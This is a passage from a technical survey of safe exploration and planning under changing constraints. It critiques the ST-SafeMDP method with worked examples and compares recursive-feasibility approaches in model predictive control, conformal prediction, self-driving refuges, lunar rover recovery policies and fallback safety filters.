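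Even the lower bound needs a rule that the published definitions don't include. M_i is the agent's lower bound for time t minus L_t for each later step. But when the agent makes its list for time i, it uses the Gaussian process's lower bound for time i − 1, which may be much lower.

The cell in the decaying-kernel example shows the difference. After one reading, its lower bounds are 0.85, 0.47, 0.26, 0.10 and −0.04 at successive steps. Suppose the threshold is zero, L_t is 0.1, and no other cell is near enough to help. The formula starts from 0.85 and subtracts 0.1 per step, so it counts the cell at seven later times. Under the published definitions, the cell stays on the list for only three, because at the fourth the agent has a lower bound of 0.10 and needs 0.2.

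The supplement covers this step with a lemma, presented as following directly from the definitions. The lemma becomes true if the agent keeps, for each state, the higher of the Gaussian process's lower bound and its earlier lower bound minus L_t per step. Both bounds are valid, so the higher one is too. TVSafeOpt, the method of Li and colleagues, already uses this rule, and the counts in the previous section's four-state example assume it.

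### The two experiments

Wachi and colleagues tested the method in simulation on random grids and a map of lunar terrain, and compared it with four alternatives. One agent moved at random, and another went wherever it would learn most, ignoring safety. The other two followed safety rules but used simpler models, one that ignored time and one that left out the kernel's joint term for place and time.

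In the table, precision is the share of cells the agent classed as safe that really were safe. Recall is the share of safe cells that the agent classed as safe.

| Method | Failures on 100 grids | Precision (grids) | Recall (grids) | Unsafe actions on the Moon | Precision (Moon) | Recall (Moon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-SafeMDP | 0 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| No joint term | 25 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 14 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
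| Time ignored | 36 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 17 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Random moves | 100 | – | – | 47 | – | – |
| Most informative moves | 100 | – | – | 55 | – | – |

The results are good evidence that how time is modeled matters and that treating place and time separately isn't enough. ST-SafeMDP also found more safe cells than the two simpler models, so it didn't avoid failures just by certifying fewer cells. Zero failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and the lunar result comes from a single map.

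The experiments provide much less evidence about the coverage objective. Both simpler models change the agent's predictions, and no comparison changes only how the agent chooses among permitted moves. A direct test would keep the kernel, the limits and the list, and replace the score with a random choice or the interval's width alone.

The metrics also don't count how often the agent had no permitted action, which is the problem the method was designed to address. An agent that got stuck in a safe cell and stopped would also have recorded no unsafe actions. Every agent in the grid test took the same number of actions, which suggests that ST-SafeMDP usually had a permitted action, but the paper doesn't explain what the agent would have done without one.

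#### How hard the grids were

Each grid had 20 by 20 cells, and the agent could stay put or move in four directions. Wachi and colleagues drew the first map of safety values from a Gaussian process with a variance of 1 and a length-scale of two cells, so the difference between neighbouring cells has a standard deviation of about 0.48. The agent assumed this difference was at most L_s = 0.1, but about 84% of neighbouring pairs would exceed that limit. The safety theorem therefore doesn't apply to these grids and can't explain the perfect precision.

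The maps then changed according to the rule

g(t + 1, s) = g(t, s) + L_t·φ·g(1, s)

where φ is a random number between −1 and 1. Every later value of a cell is thus its first value multiplied by a factor, which starts at 1 and moves by at most 0.1 per step. If φ is the same for the whole map, as the formula suggests, the safest cells stay the safest as long as the factor is positive. Dangerous areas grow and shrink around the same centres, and no danger moves across the map. This makes the current safety value an unusually good guide to where the agent will be safe later.

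The paper doesn't give the threshold or run length for this experiment, so it isn't clear how much the safe set shrank. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that roughly three quarters of the cells were safe. With so many safe cells, an agent may rarely come close to a dead end, whichever permitted move it chooses.

#### How the lunar map was made

The lunar map covers one square kilometre near the south pole, divided into a 100 by 100 grid of 10-metre cells. Each cell's safety value is its brightness on a scale from −0.5 to 1.5, and the threshold is −0.25. Few images of the same area were available, so Wachi and colleagues took five from a lunar orbiter and interpolated between them to make 200 frames. They set the frames about 1.8 hours apart, for a mission of about 15 days.

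About 50 interpolated frames separate one real image from the next. A cell that is bright in one image and dark in the next fades evenly over about 90 hours. At the speeds Fong gives for polar shadows, a shadow's edge would cross a 10-metre cell in nine minutes to three hours. The experiment uses real terrain, but the interpolation removes the sudden changes that make real shadows dangerous.

The agent assumed that brightness changes by at most L_t = 0.01 per frame. Over the 50 frames between two images, that allows a change of 0.5, a quarter of the scale. A cell that went from full light to full darkness in that time would change by 0.04 per frame on average, four times the assumed limit.

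### A dead end that coverage does not detect

A constructed example with five cells shows how an agent can pass every test in ST-SafeMDP and still get stuck. The cells run from −3 to +1. The agent starts in cell 0 and can wait or move one cell per step. The threshold is zero, L_s is 0.5 and L_t is 0.1. Cell +1 is a refuge with a constant safety value of 0.35. The other cells also start at 0.35 but lose 0.1 per step. The agent always knows the present values exactly and relies on L_t for future values.

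| Time | Value in cells −3 to 0 | Cells on the agent's list | Viable cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | −3 to +1 | −3 to +1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −3 to +1 | −2 to +1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −3 to +1 | −1 to +1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 and +1 | 0 and +1 |
| 4 | −0.05 | +1 | +1 |

Suppose the agent moves to cell −1 at time 1 and to cell −2 at time 2. Each cell is on the list when the agent arrives. At time 3 it can reach cells −3, −2 and −1, but none of them is on the list then. The refuge is still certified and counts towards safe coverage, but it is three moves away.

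The three cells within reach are safe at time 3, with a value of 0.05. They are off the list because the agent can't certify any way to continue from them at time 4. If it ignored this test, it would gain only one more safe step, because every cell except the refuge is unsafe at time 4 and the agent can't reach the refuge before time 5.

The agent's mistake was moving to cell −2. If it had waited in cell −1 at time 2, it could have reached cell 0 at time 3 and the refuge at time 4. Turning back to cell 0 at time 2 would also have saved it.

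#### Why the returnability test allows the move

Cell −2 passes the returnability test for time 2 because the agent can go from there to a state certified for time 3, when all five cells are certified. However, only cells 0 and +1 will be on the list at time 3, because a listed cell must also have a way to continue to time 4.

The original requirement, that every state on one list has an action leading to the next list, would have caught this. It would leave only cells −1, 0 and +1 on the list for time 2, and these are the viable cells. Applied backward from the final time, the requirement is the viability recursion with certified states in place of truly safe ones. The set G(t − 1, t + 1), which replaces this requirement, omits the next list's returnability test, so the requirement no longer carries back from one step to the previous one.

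Looking two steps ahead would keep the agent out of cell −2 at time 2 but wouldn't solve the problem in general. An agent that started in cell −2 could still move to cell −3 at time 1, because it could certify every cell for times 2 and 3. The refuge would then be four moves away, with only three steps left.

#### Why the coverage objective allows the move

The lists in the table don't depend on where the agent is. A state stays on the list if it was there one step before, even if the agent is now too far away to use it. From time 2 to time 6, safe coverage is 5 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10 whether the agent goes to cell −2, −1 or 0, so the objective doesn't distinguish the move that traps the agent from the two that save it.

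A large certified set can still help an agent whose position isn't critical, because more safe states usually mean more routes. But the number of certified states depends only on the map and the readings, while viability also depends on how far the agent can travel in time.

#### Does the score prevent this?

The actual algorithm chooses by the score μ + p·w, which combines estimated safety and uncertainty, instead of calculating coverage. A defender could argue that this draws the agent towards states that will stay safe.

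In the five-cell example, it does if the intervals are equally wide. At time 1 the refuge has a higher value than cells −1 and 0, so the agent goes there and can stay. But the weight on uncertainty can reverse this choice. Suppose the lower bounds are the values in the table and the intervals extend slightly above them. All five cells are certified, so there are no expanders. The agent therefore compares every listed state within one move. With p = 3, the scores are as follows.

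| Time of arrival | Cell | Interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.390 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.285 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.35 to 0.36 | 0.385 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.360 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.290 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.185 |

The agent goes to cell −1 and then to cell −2. At time 2, the interval is 0.06 wide at cell −2 and 0.04 wide at cell −1. With p = 3, the 0.02 difference counts as much as 0.06 of estimated safety.

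A smaller p would have sent the agent to the refuge at time 1. It would help less if the agent were already in cell −1, because the refuge is two moves from there and the algorithm scores only states within one move. Those states are all equally safe, so their values don't indicate the direction of the refuge. The estimated value is a better guide where safety rises gradually towards a refuge, as in the shrinking interval, where every move inward leads to a safer position.

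### Counting only the states the agent can reach

One possible repair is to count a listed state only if the agent can reach it in time by moving through other listed states. For the decision at time 2, this gives different results for the three moves.

| Cell at time 2 | Safe coverage, times 3 to 6 | States within reach, times 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |

Maximising the sum can still lead an agent into a dead end. Suppose one move gives the agent ten reachable safe states at each of the next two steps and none after that, while another gives it one at each of the next ten steps. The totals are 20 and 10, so the agent would choose the first move and have no safe states left after two steps.

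The number of listed states the agent can reach at the final time matters more for survival. If it is at least one, the agent has a safe plan for the whole period. An agent could first discard the moves for which this number is zero and then use the sum to choose among the rest. But without new readings, every margin eventually runs out, so over a long period the final number may be zero for every move. The agent then has to choose by some measure of how many options it has and how long they last, which coverage was meant to provide.

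Planners can already limit their calculations to states the agent can reach. Duckworth, Lacerda and Hawes describe such a planner in *Time-Bounded Mission Planning in Time-Varying Domains with Semi-MDPs and Gaussian Processes* (2020), for robots that must finish a mission by a deadline while conditions change. One of their examples is a marine vehicle in ocean currents. The vehicle measures the current where it is, and a Gaussian process predicts the current at other places and times.

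The planner faces a circular problem much like the one in ST-SafeMDP. The current on the way to a place affects when the vehicle arrives, and the arrival time determines which current it meets there. Duckworth and colleagues deal with this by simulating one move at a time. The planner picks a next location, predicts the current there, draws a travel time that fits the prediction, and moves the clock forward. It repeats this to build a tree of possible journeys, in which each entry records a place and an arrival time. After each real move, the vehicle takes new measurements and plans again.

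The planner was tested on 90 simulated missions, using forecasts of real currents in three regions of the Atlantic and the seas around it. When deadlines were tight, it succeeded more often than a planner that assumed fixed travel times. It also needed much more computing time.

This planner maximises the chance of meeting a deadline and doesn't enforce a safety threshold. The same kind of search could estimate an agent's chance of staying safe if it counted a simulated journey as a success only when every state on it was safe on arrival. In the five-cell example, every journey through cell −2 at time 2 would fail. The estimate would come from a limited number of simulated journeys, so it wouldn't be a guarantee.

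### Safe exploration under change since 2018

Wachi and colleagues ended their paper by proposing to extend the method to agents that also collect rewards. Two years later, *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) presented SNO-MDP, an algorithm for such agents, but only in surroundings that don't change. The agent first expands its certified set and then looks for the most reward inside it.

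The 2023 paper by Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues also deals with changing conditions, but in a different form. Each action has a fixed but unknown safety cost, while the limit on that cost changes from step to step. The agent learns each limit only when it applies. In a test on 100 random grids with changing limits, SNO-MDP broke the limit at least once in 87 cases, and the new algorithm, MASE, in none. The test didn't include ST-SafeMDP, which the paper doesn't cite.

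In the 2023 paper's two simulated robot tasks, the agent ran out of actions it could certify in 154 and 397 of 500 training episodes. It received a penalty for the move that led to each dead end, so that it would learn to avoid such moves. In the last 100 episodes, it still ran out 24 and 46 times. MASE can learn this way because it is allowed to stop and start again from a safe state, which a rover far from its base can't do.

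Its theory includes an argument, missing from ST-SafeMDP, that a permitted action should exist. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the best policy always keeps its cost at least ζ below the limit. They then suppose that the agent knows every cost to within ζ/2. If ζ is 0.2, the agent's estimate for an action of the best policy is at most 0.1 too high, and its confidence interval adds at most another 0.1. The upper end of the interval is therefore no higher than the limit, so the agent can certify the action.

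This shows an agent with accurate enough estimates can follow the best policy without running out of actions. It doesn't protect an agent that is still learning, or one that has already left the best policy's path. The assumption about ζ also means the starting state has to be viable with some margin.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways to write a safety requirement. Two allow the limit to change over time. One applies to the expected cost at each step, and the other, which the survey credits to the 2023 paper, must hold with certainty at every step. In all seven, the agent maximises reward subject to the safety requirement, and none uses the number of future safe states as the objective.

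Other work on changing conditions allows some violations. Ding and Lavaei's *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* limits the total change over the whole run instead of the change per step. A total of 1 could be a hundred changes of 0.01 or a single jump of 1, so a certificate based on L_t would have to allow for a jump of 1 at every step.

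Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study uncertain safety thresholds that have to be estimated. They prove that total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. For example, if it equaled the square root of that number, it would be 10 after 100 episodes and 100 after 10,000. The average would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 per episode, but violations could continue indefinitely. This could be acceptable for a system that can recover from a violation, but not for a rover whose battery dies at the first violation.

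Methods that aim for safety at every step often keep the system in a region it never has to leave. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), the controller uses a function V that is zero at the target state and grows with distance from it. At each step, it looks for the input closest to its usual one that keeps V from rising, even if the unknown part of the system's behaviour is as unfavourable as the confidence interval allows. As long as V never rises, the system can't leave the region it started in.

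The proof still assumes that some input meets this condition. The algorithm includes a slack variable, which lets the controller violate the condition for a penalty, so it always has an input to apply. If the controller needs too much slack, V can rise and the guarantee no longer holds.

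## Planning so that a safe plan always remains

An agent with one complete safe plan needs few other safe states, as long as it knows that at its next step it can continue this plan or replace it with another safe one. A planner is recursively feasible if having a safe plan now means that it will have one at every later step.

Engineers have studied this property mainly in model predictive control. At each step, the agent plans its actions for a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon. It takes the first action, observes the result and plans again. Replanning lets it use new information, but each new plan also has to cover a later period, which may have no safe way through.

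The agent at x = 8 in the shrinking interval has this problem if it plans two time units ahead. It has a safe plan at t = 0 but none at t = 1, when the plan must extend to t = 3.

### The usual proof and where it fails

Designers usually prevent this by making every plan end in a terminal set, a set of safe states from which the agent always has an action that keeps it in the set. For a robot that can stop, among stationary obstacles, the terminal set could contain every state in which the robot is at rest and clear of the obstacles.

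Suppose the agent's plan takes it through the states x_1, x_2, …, x_N, with x_N in the terminal set. After the first action, it is at x_1. It can reuse the rest of the old plan, from x_2 to x_N, and add one action that keeps it in the terminal set, which gives it a new safe plan with N steps. The agent may find a better plan, but it can always use this one, and the same argument applies at the next step.

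The proof assumes that the agent arrives where it planned to, that the states from x_2 to x_N are still allowed, and that the terminal set is still safe. If the agent knows exactly how conditions will change, it can check each state in the plan against the conditions at the time it will reach that state, so the rest of the plan remains valid. But the terminal set may not stay safe, because a place that is lit when the plan ends can be dark an hour later.

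Forecasts cause a further problem, because any revision to a forecast can rule out a state in the middle of the old plan. In their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain that recursive feasibility is hard to ensure among moving agents because the constraints depend on predictions that the planner hasn't made yet.

### Keeping the old forecasts

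*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) solves this problem for missions with a fixed end time. A robot moves among people whose paths it can't control. At each step it observes them, forecasts their positions at every remaining step and plans its route to the end of the mission.

The method first has to determine how wrong the forecasts might be. It uses conformal prediction, which turns past forecast errors into regions that contain the true positions with a chosen probability. Here t is the time when the robot makes a forecast and τ is the later time that the forecast is about:

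1. The designer trains a predictor on some recorded paths. For each pair of times t and τ, σ(τ|t) is the largest error on these paths.
2. The designer runs the predictor on a separate set of K calibration paths and divides each error by the matching σ. The score of a path is the largest of these ratios.
3. The designer sorts the K scores and picks the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This score is R.
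4. The region for each forecast contains everything within C(τ|t) = R·σ(τ|t) of the predicted position.

If a new path comes from the same distribution as the calibration paths, its score is at most R with probability at least 1 − δ. The score is the largest ratio on the path, so when it is at most R, the errors of all forecasts made during the mission are within their regions.

A joint score also needs much less data than a separate guarantee for each forecast. A mission of 20 steps involves 210 pairs of times. If δ is 10% and is split equally among the pairs, the designer needs at least 2,099 calibration paths to get regions of finite size. With the joint score, nine paths are enough, although more give a steadier result.

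#### Accepting a state if any forecast clears it

Let c(x, Y) measure how far the robot's state x is from breaking the safety rule when the other agents are at Y. The rule is satisfied when c is zero or more. L limits how much c can change per unit of error in Y. At time t, the planner accepts state x for a future time τ if

maximum over s = 0, …, t of [ c(x, Ŷ(τ|s)) − L·C(τ|s) ] ≥ 0

where Ŷ(τ|s) is the position that the robot predicted at time s. In other words, the planner accepts a state if at least one forecast made so far shows that it is safe. This is valid because a person will be in only one place at time τ, and if all the regions are right, that place is in every one of them. A state that is clear of any one region is therefore safe.

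Each new forecast adds another term to the maximum, which can never lower it, so the set of accepted states for a given future time never shrinks. Every state in the old plan remains acceptable, and the rest of that plan is still valid at the next step. The robot doesn't need to add an action at the end, because the horizon always ends at the same moment.

#### An example with two forecasts

Suppose a robot in a corridor has to be at a charging point at 6 metres at time 5. At time 0, it predicts that a pedestrian will be at 3 metres at time 5, with an error of at most 2 metres. The pedestrian could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 5 metres, so the charging point is clear. At time 2, the robot predicts that the pedestrian will be at 5 metres at time 5, with an error of at most 1.5 metres. The pedestrian could now be anywhere from 3.5 to 6.5 metres, which includes the charging point.

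| Forecasts used at time 2 | Blocked at time 5 | Charging point accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new one | 3.5 to 6.5 m | no |
| Both | 3.5 to 5 m | yes |

A planner that uses only the latest forecast no longer has a plan, even though both forecasts may be right. If they are, the pedestrian will be between 3.5 and 5 metres. The new forecast also clears positions from 1 to 3.5 metres, which the first one had blocked.

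The rule offers no protection if the regions don't overlap. Suppose the second region ran from 6 to 9 metres. Every position would be clear of at least one region, so the planner would accept the whole corridor. At least one forecast must be wrong, and the method allows for this with probability δ. A designer could treat non-overlapping regions as a sign that the guarantee has failed.

### What the tests and the theorem show

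Stamouli and colleagues tested the planner in simulation with three pedestrians and a mission of 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. They used 2,000 paths for training and 610 for calibration, with δ = 10%. They compared the planner with one from 2023 that gives each forecast its own guarantee and uses only the latest forecast.

In the one mission presented in detail, the older planner accepted the target at time 0 but rejected it at time 2, which left the planner without a plan. The new planner accepted the target at all four times shown. This illustrates the difference well, but a single mission doesn't show how often the older planner fails.

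Of 1,000 test paths, 973 stayed within the new regions and 984 within the older ones. Stamouli and colleagues conclude that their regions are tighter. However, the theory predicts coverage of about 90% if the test and calibration paths come from the same distribution. Coverage of 97.3% is safe, but it is so far above 90% that the test paths may have differed from the calibration paths.

A larger experiment in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues gives better evidence for joint scores. The target was to cover 95% of simulated pedestrian paths. Over 500 repetitions, separate guarantees covered 99.4% on average, while joint scores covered 94.6%. The separate guarantees were therefore much more cautious than necessary.

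The theorem has several conditions:

- The robot has a safe plan for the whole mission at the start. This may fail on a long mission, where early forecasts of the final steps are vague and their regions large.
- The mission has a fixed end. The theorem doesn't cover what happens to the robot afterwards.
- The robot moves exactly as planned.
- The robot doesn't influence the other agents. This excludes the cooperation that Trautman found so important in the dining hall.
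- The calibration paths come from the same distribution as the paths in the mission.

The last two conditions can fail together, because people may walk differently when a robot is present. Lindemann and colleagues describe a result for this case. If the robot's presence changes the distribution of paths, the probability of coverage falls by at most an amount that depends on the size of the change.

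Only the safety part of the theorem depends on probability. If the other conditions hold, the planner has a plan at every step of every run, because it never discards a forecast under which the old plan was safe. When a region is wrong, the planner still has a plan, but it may be unsafe. By contrast, the safety theorem for ST-SafeMDP covers whether the next state is safe, but not whether there is a next state.

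An agent can get the same protection without conformal prediction. If it uses a Gaussian process and keeps the highest lower bound it has computed for each cell and future time, as in the coverage analysis by Wachi and colleagues, it can't lose a certified route to the end of its mission. Such a route is hard to find, however, because a single reading on the line of cells lasts at most three steps.

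### Planners whose horizon keeps moving

Many agents have no fixed end to plan for, so they always plan a set number of steps ahead. Each new plan then includes a step the old plan didn't cover. Keeping old forecasts protects the steps the two plans share but doesn't guarantee a safe state at the new step. Lindemann and colleagues call a full solution an open problem. They note that designers can add slack variables in practice, but the planner then no longer guarantees safety.

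Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, prove recursive feasibility for a moving horizon in a simpler setting, where random disturbances push the system off course but the limits on its state never change. They split the state into a planned part, which follows the known dynamics exactly, and an error caused by the disturbances. Conformal prediction gives a region for the error at every step of the mission.

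The planner tightens its limits by the size of these regions, so the real state stays within the original limits as long as the error stays in its region. Each new plan starts from the state the old plan predicted instead of the measured state. A disturbance therefore can't invalidate the old plan, and the usual proof works with a terminal set that satisfies all the tightened limits.

In a simulation, Vogel and colleagues planned 20 steps ahead to keep an inverted pendulum within its limits for 100 steps, allowing a failure rate of 10%. With noisy measurements, 99% of 1,000 runs stayed within the limits, and the error regions covered 92.3% of the error paths. The work shows that conformal prediction can be combined with a moving horizon, but it doesn't solve the problem of moving constraints. The mission also has to be finite, because the designer must calculate the error regions for all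 its steps in advance.

Changes that repeat are easier to plan for. In *Towards Fast and Safety-Guaranteed Trajectory Planning and Tracking for Time-Varying Systems* (2024), Siriya, Chen and Pu present a method that lets a vehicle replan while its dynamics and disturbances change. Its safety guarantee generally covers only a limited period, but it extends to missions of any length if the changes repeat. They tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle in waves.

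### Ending every plan in a refuge

Another way to deal with a moving horizon is to find a terminal set that stays safe even as other things move. For example, a car can often stop behind the vehicle in front. *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek and Althoff, builds on this with invariably safe sets, which apply the idea of the viability kernel to traffic. A state belongs to such a set if the car can keep moving from it to further safe states indefinitely without a collision.

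Pek and Althoff start with a car at rest behind a stopped vehicle, within a permitted area of the lane. They work backwards to find the earlier states from which the car can reach this safe state. The full calculation is too slow to use while driving, so they use a smaller set with two kinds of states. In the first, the car is far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if that vehicle brakes hard. In the second, the car has enough room to swerve into the next lane and keep a safe distance once it gets there.

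If both vehicles can brake at the same rate a, the distance needed for stopping is

v²/2a − v_b²/2a + v·r

where v is the car's speed, v_b is the speed of the vehicle in front and r is the reaction time. In one of their examples, the car travels at 20 metres per second when a vehicle moving at 13.5 cuts in 15 metres ahead. With a = 8 metres per second squared and r = 0.3 seconds, stopping safely would take 19.6 metres. The car is still in the invariably safe set because it can change lanes, but if it continues as planned, that option lasts for only 0.15 seconds.

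Another example shows why it helps to check where a plan ends. The car considers two ways to overtake, each lasting 3.5 seconds and free of collisions. The second plan ends 2.7 metres further on than the first, at 11.1 metres per second instead of 10.3. Only the first ends in the invariably safe set, because after the second the car couldn't stop without hitting the next vehicle if that vehicle braked hard.

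Computing the set and checking a final state took less than 0.3 milliseconds. The set left out few usable states, since its edge was never more than 3.1 metres from the edge of a larger set known to contain every safe state.

#### Keeping the last safe fallback

In a journal paper, Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, turn these refuges into a rule for driving:

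1. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable route based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The system works out everything they could legally do and finds the last point on the route from which the car can still avoid a collision.
3. From that point, it plans an emergency manoeuvre that ends in an invariably safe state.
4. If this succeeds, the car starts the new route. If not, it continues with the previous one, including its emergency manoeuvre if necessary.

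The car always has a safe plan because it keeps each one until it has another. New observations don't invalidate the old emergency manoeuvre, because the system has already checked it against every legal movement of other road users. As long as they obey the rules, observing them can only rule out some of those movements. Keeping the old forecasts has the same effect in the method of Stamouli and colleagues.

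Planning for every legal movement by other road users can leave very little free space, which could cause the freezing robot problem. The rule reduces this risk because only the emergency manoeuvre has to be safe against all those movements for the whole period. Pek and Althoff tested the method on a BMW and in recorded city traffic, and report that it didn't make the car overly conservative.

*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) similarly pairs an optimistic plan with a backup that allows for the worst case and ends in a terminal set. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the idea when something blocks the car's view. The car acts on an optimistic plan only if it also has a safe fallback for the next step, and otherwise follows the fallback it already has. The guarantee assumes that the car starts with a safe fallback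 and doesn't underestimate where other road users could go.

All these refuges depend on how other people drive. Stopping behind a stationary vehicle is safe only if the drivers behind also stop. Pek and Althoff assume, for example, that nobody reverses in a lane or speeds up while another car is overtaking them. They argue that the car wouldn't be to blame if somebody broke these rules, but it could still crash.

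In some manoeuvres, the car can't avoid relying on assumptions about other road users. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* marks a point of no return and a point of guaranteed arrival on a planned route. These points separate the sections with a lasting safety guarantee from those where the car relies on its assumptions. The method makes the sections that rely on assumptions as short as possible before the car sets off.

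### Refuges for a solar-powered rover

If a fault delays a rover in a dark crater, the rover also needs a refuge. In *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions*, Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2023) plan how such a rover can get back to safety.

VIPER's planners define a safe haven by how long it stays sunlit while the Earth is below the horizon. Lamarre and colleagues point out that a rover may reach a haven and still run out of power if it arrives with a low battery just before a long shadow. They therefore define safety by place, arrival time and battery charge. For each place, they work backwards from a deadline to find the minimum charge the rover needs on arrival so that, after switching to a low-power mode, it still has enough energy at the deadline.

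For example, suppose a place is in full sun until a 50-hour shadow begins, and the deadline is the end of the shadow. In the paper's model, the rover's panels produce about 615 watts in full sun, the rover uses 40 watts while hibernating, and it must have 1,000 watt-hours left at the deadline.

| Arrival | Least charge needed (watt-hours) |
|---|---|
| 4 hours before the shadow | 700 |
| 1 hour before the shadow | 2,425 |
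| As the shadow begins | 3,000 |
| 20 hours into the shadow | 2,200 |
| 40 hours into the shadow | 1,400 |

A rover with 2,000 watt-hours would be safe if it arrived four hours before the shadow but not if it arrived one hour before. Whether a place is safe therefore depends partly on when the rover arrives.

#### Planning for faults

The rover in the model has one fault per kilometre on average, and each fault stops it for five hours. The map is divided into cells 240 metres wide, so driving straight into the next cell on level ground carries a 21% chance of at least one fault. There is no limit to how many faults can occur, so no plan can guarantee that the rover will reach a refuge. Lamarre and colleagues instead look for the policy with the lowest risk. The risk is 0 in a safe state and 1 after a failure, and in any other state it is

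risk(x) = minimum over actions of the average risk of the next state

The calculation works backwards, like the one for the viability kernel, but gives a probability instead of a yes or no. The result is a policy that gives the rover's best action after any sequence of faults. A policy is useful here because the best refuge can change during the drive. In the simulations, successful drives from the same starting state ended almost a kilometre apart, depending on when the faults occurred.

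To make the calculation manageable, the planner divides time into hours and battery charge into steps of 100 watt-hours. Rounding can make a dangerous state look safer than it is, so the planner always rounds the charge down. Arriving later may be safer or riskier, so it rounds time both up and down and uses the higher risk.

Lamarre and colleagues tested this on maps of real terrain near the Moon's south pole, with sunlight calculated for August 2029. They simulated a million fault sequences from each of 100 starting states and compared the cautious method with two common ways of rounding. Both common ways sometimes underestimated the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, but the cautious method never did. The cautious method often overestimated the risk, especially on long drives, where the rounding errors add up. It could also miss a brief danger if the time steps were too long.

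### One refuge or many safe states

In the five-cell example from the previous section, a refuge rule distinguishes the move that trapped the agent from the moves that saved it, which safe coverage didn't do. Suppose the designer knows from a shadow calculation that cell +1 will stay safe, and allows a move only if the agent can then reach that cell through cells it has already certified for the times it would be in them. At time 1, the agent is in cell −1 and chooses where to be at time 2.

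| Cell at time 2 | Safe coverage | Rest of the route to the refuge | Lowest margin on the way | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10 | −1, 0, +1 | −0.05 | no |
| −1 | 10 | 0, +1 | 0.05 | yes |
| 0 | 10 | +1 | 0.15 | yes |

The route from cell −2 fails because the agent would need cell 0 at time 4, and it can't certify that cell so far ahead.

The refuge rule also limits how far the agent can travel. Suppose the agent starts in a refuge on the long line of cells, with L_s and L_t both 0.1, and every reading elsewhere gives a margin of 0.35 in its current cell. Without the rule, it could drive along the line indefinitely, with seven cells certified at each step. The rule keeps it within two cells of the refuge if all it knows about the refuge is that it stays safe. To return from the third cell, the agent would need to enter the cell next to the refuge three steps after its last reading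 in the second cell, and the guaranteed value there would be 0.35 − 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.05. It can travel further only if there is another refuge no more than four cells from the first.

This caution is unnecessary if the whole line stays safe, but the agent can't know that in advance. The rule also needs information beyond the agent's own readings, because a certificate based on those readings soon expires. The driving studies get this information from traffic rules, and the rover study gets it from maps of future sunlight. Wachi and colleagues designed ST-SafeMDP for an agent that lacks such information and may have no refuge it can rely on.

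When the agent knows of a refuge, it can use safe coverage to choose among the moves the refuge rule allows. Coverage then helps it explore, and its survival no longer depends on the count.

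## What an agent does when no action is permitted

An agent that maintains a safe plan can still lose it if its assumptions fail, for example because a forecast is wrong, a fault delays a rover, or another driver breaks the traffic rules. The agent may then have no permitted action, but it still has to do something, even if it only waits. Each of its main options has a different drawback.

| Response | What the agent gives up | Guarantee that survives |
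|---|---|---|
| Stop the algorithm | The task | The algorithm chooses no unsafe action, but the machine may still become unsafe |
| Take a fallback action | The task, at least for a while | Safety, if the fallback is known to work from this state |
| Relax the safety rule at a penalty | Safety at some steps | The planner always has an action |
| Choose the least risky action | Any fixed limit on risk | The lowest risk at the next step, if the estimates rank the actions correctly |
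| Leave the safe set and return by a deadline | Safety until the deadline | Safety at the deadline, if the model is right and the agent can move fast enough |

### Stopping or falling back

TVSafeOpt stops when its certified safe set is empty. This works for an algorithm that tunes a machine between trials, because nothing happens until the next trial. But if a rover's planner stops, the rover stays where it is and the shadow still reaches it.

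A fallback policy specifies what the agent does when no action is permitted. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, called a safety filter. It consists of a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy, and a rule for when the fallback takes over.

A filter can check that the fallback works before the agent needs it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes model predictive shielding, which simulates the fallback from the state that a proposed action would lead to. If the fallback would work from there, the agent may take the action. Otherwise the agent starts the fallback immediately from its current state, where the previous check showed that it works. An agent that looks for a fallback only after it runs out of permitted actions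 has no assurance that one will work.

Most filters switch to the fallback abruptly. Cao and colleagues instead blend it with the action that the learning policy proposes:

executed action = (1 − q) · proposed action + q · fallback action

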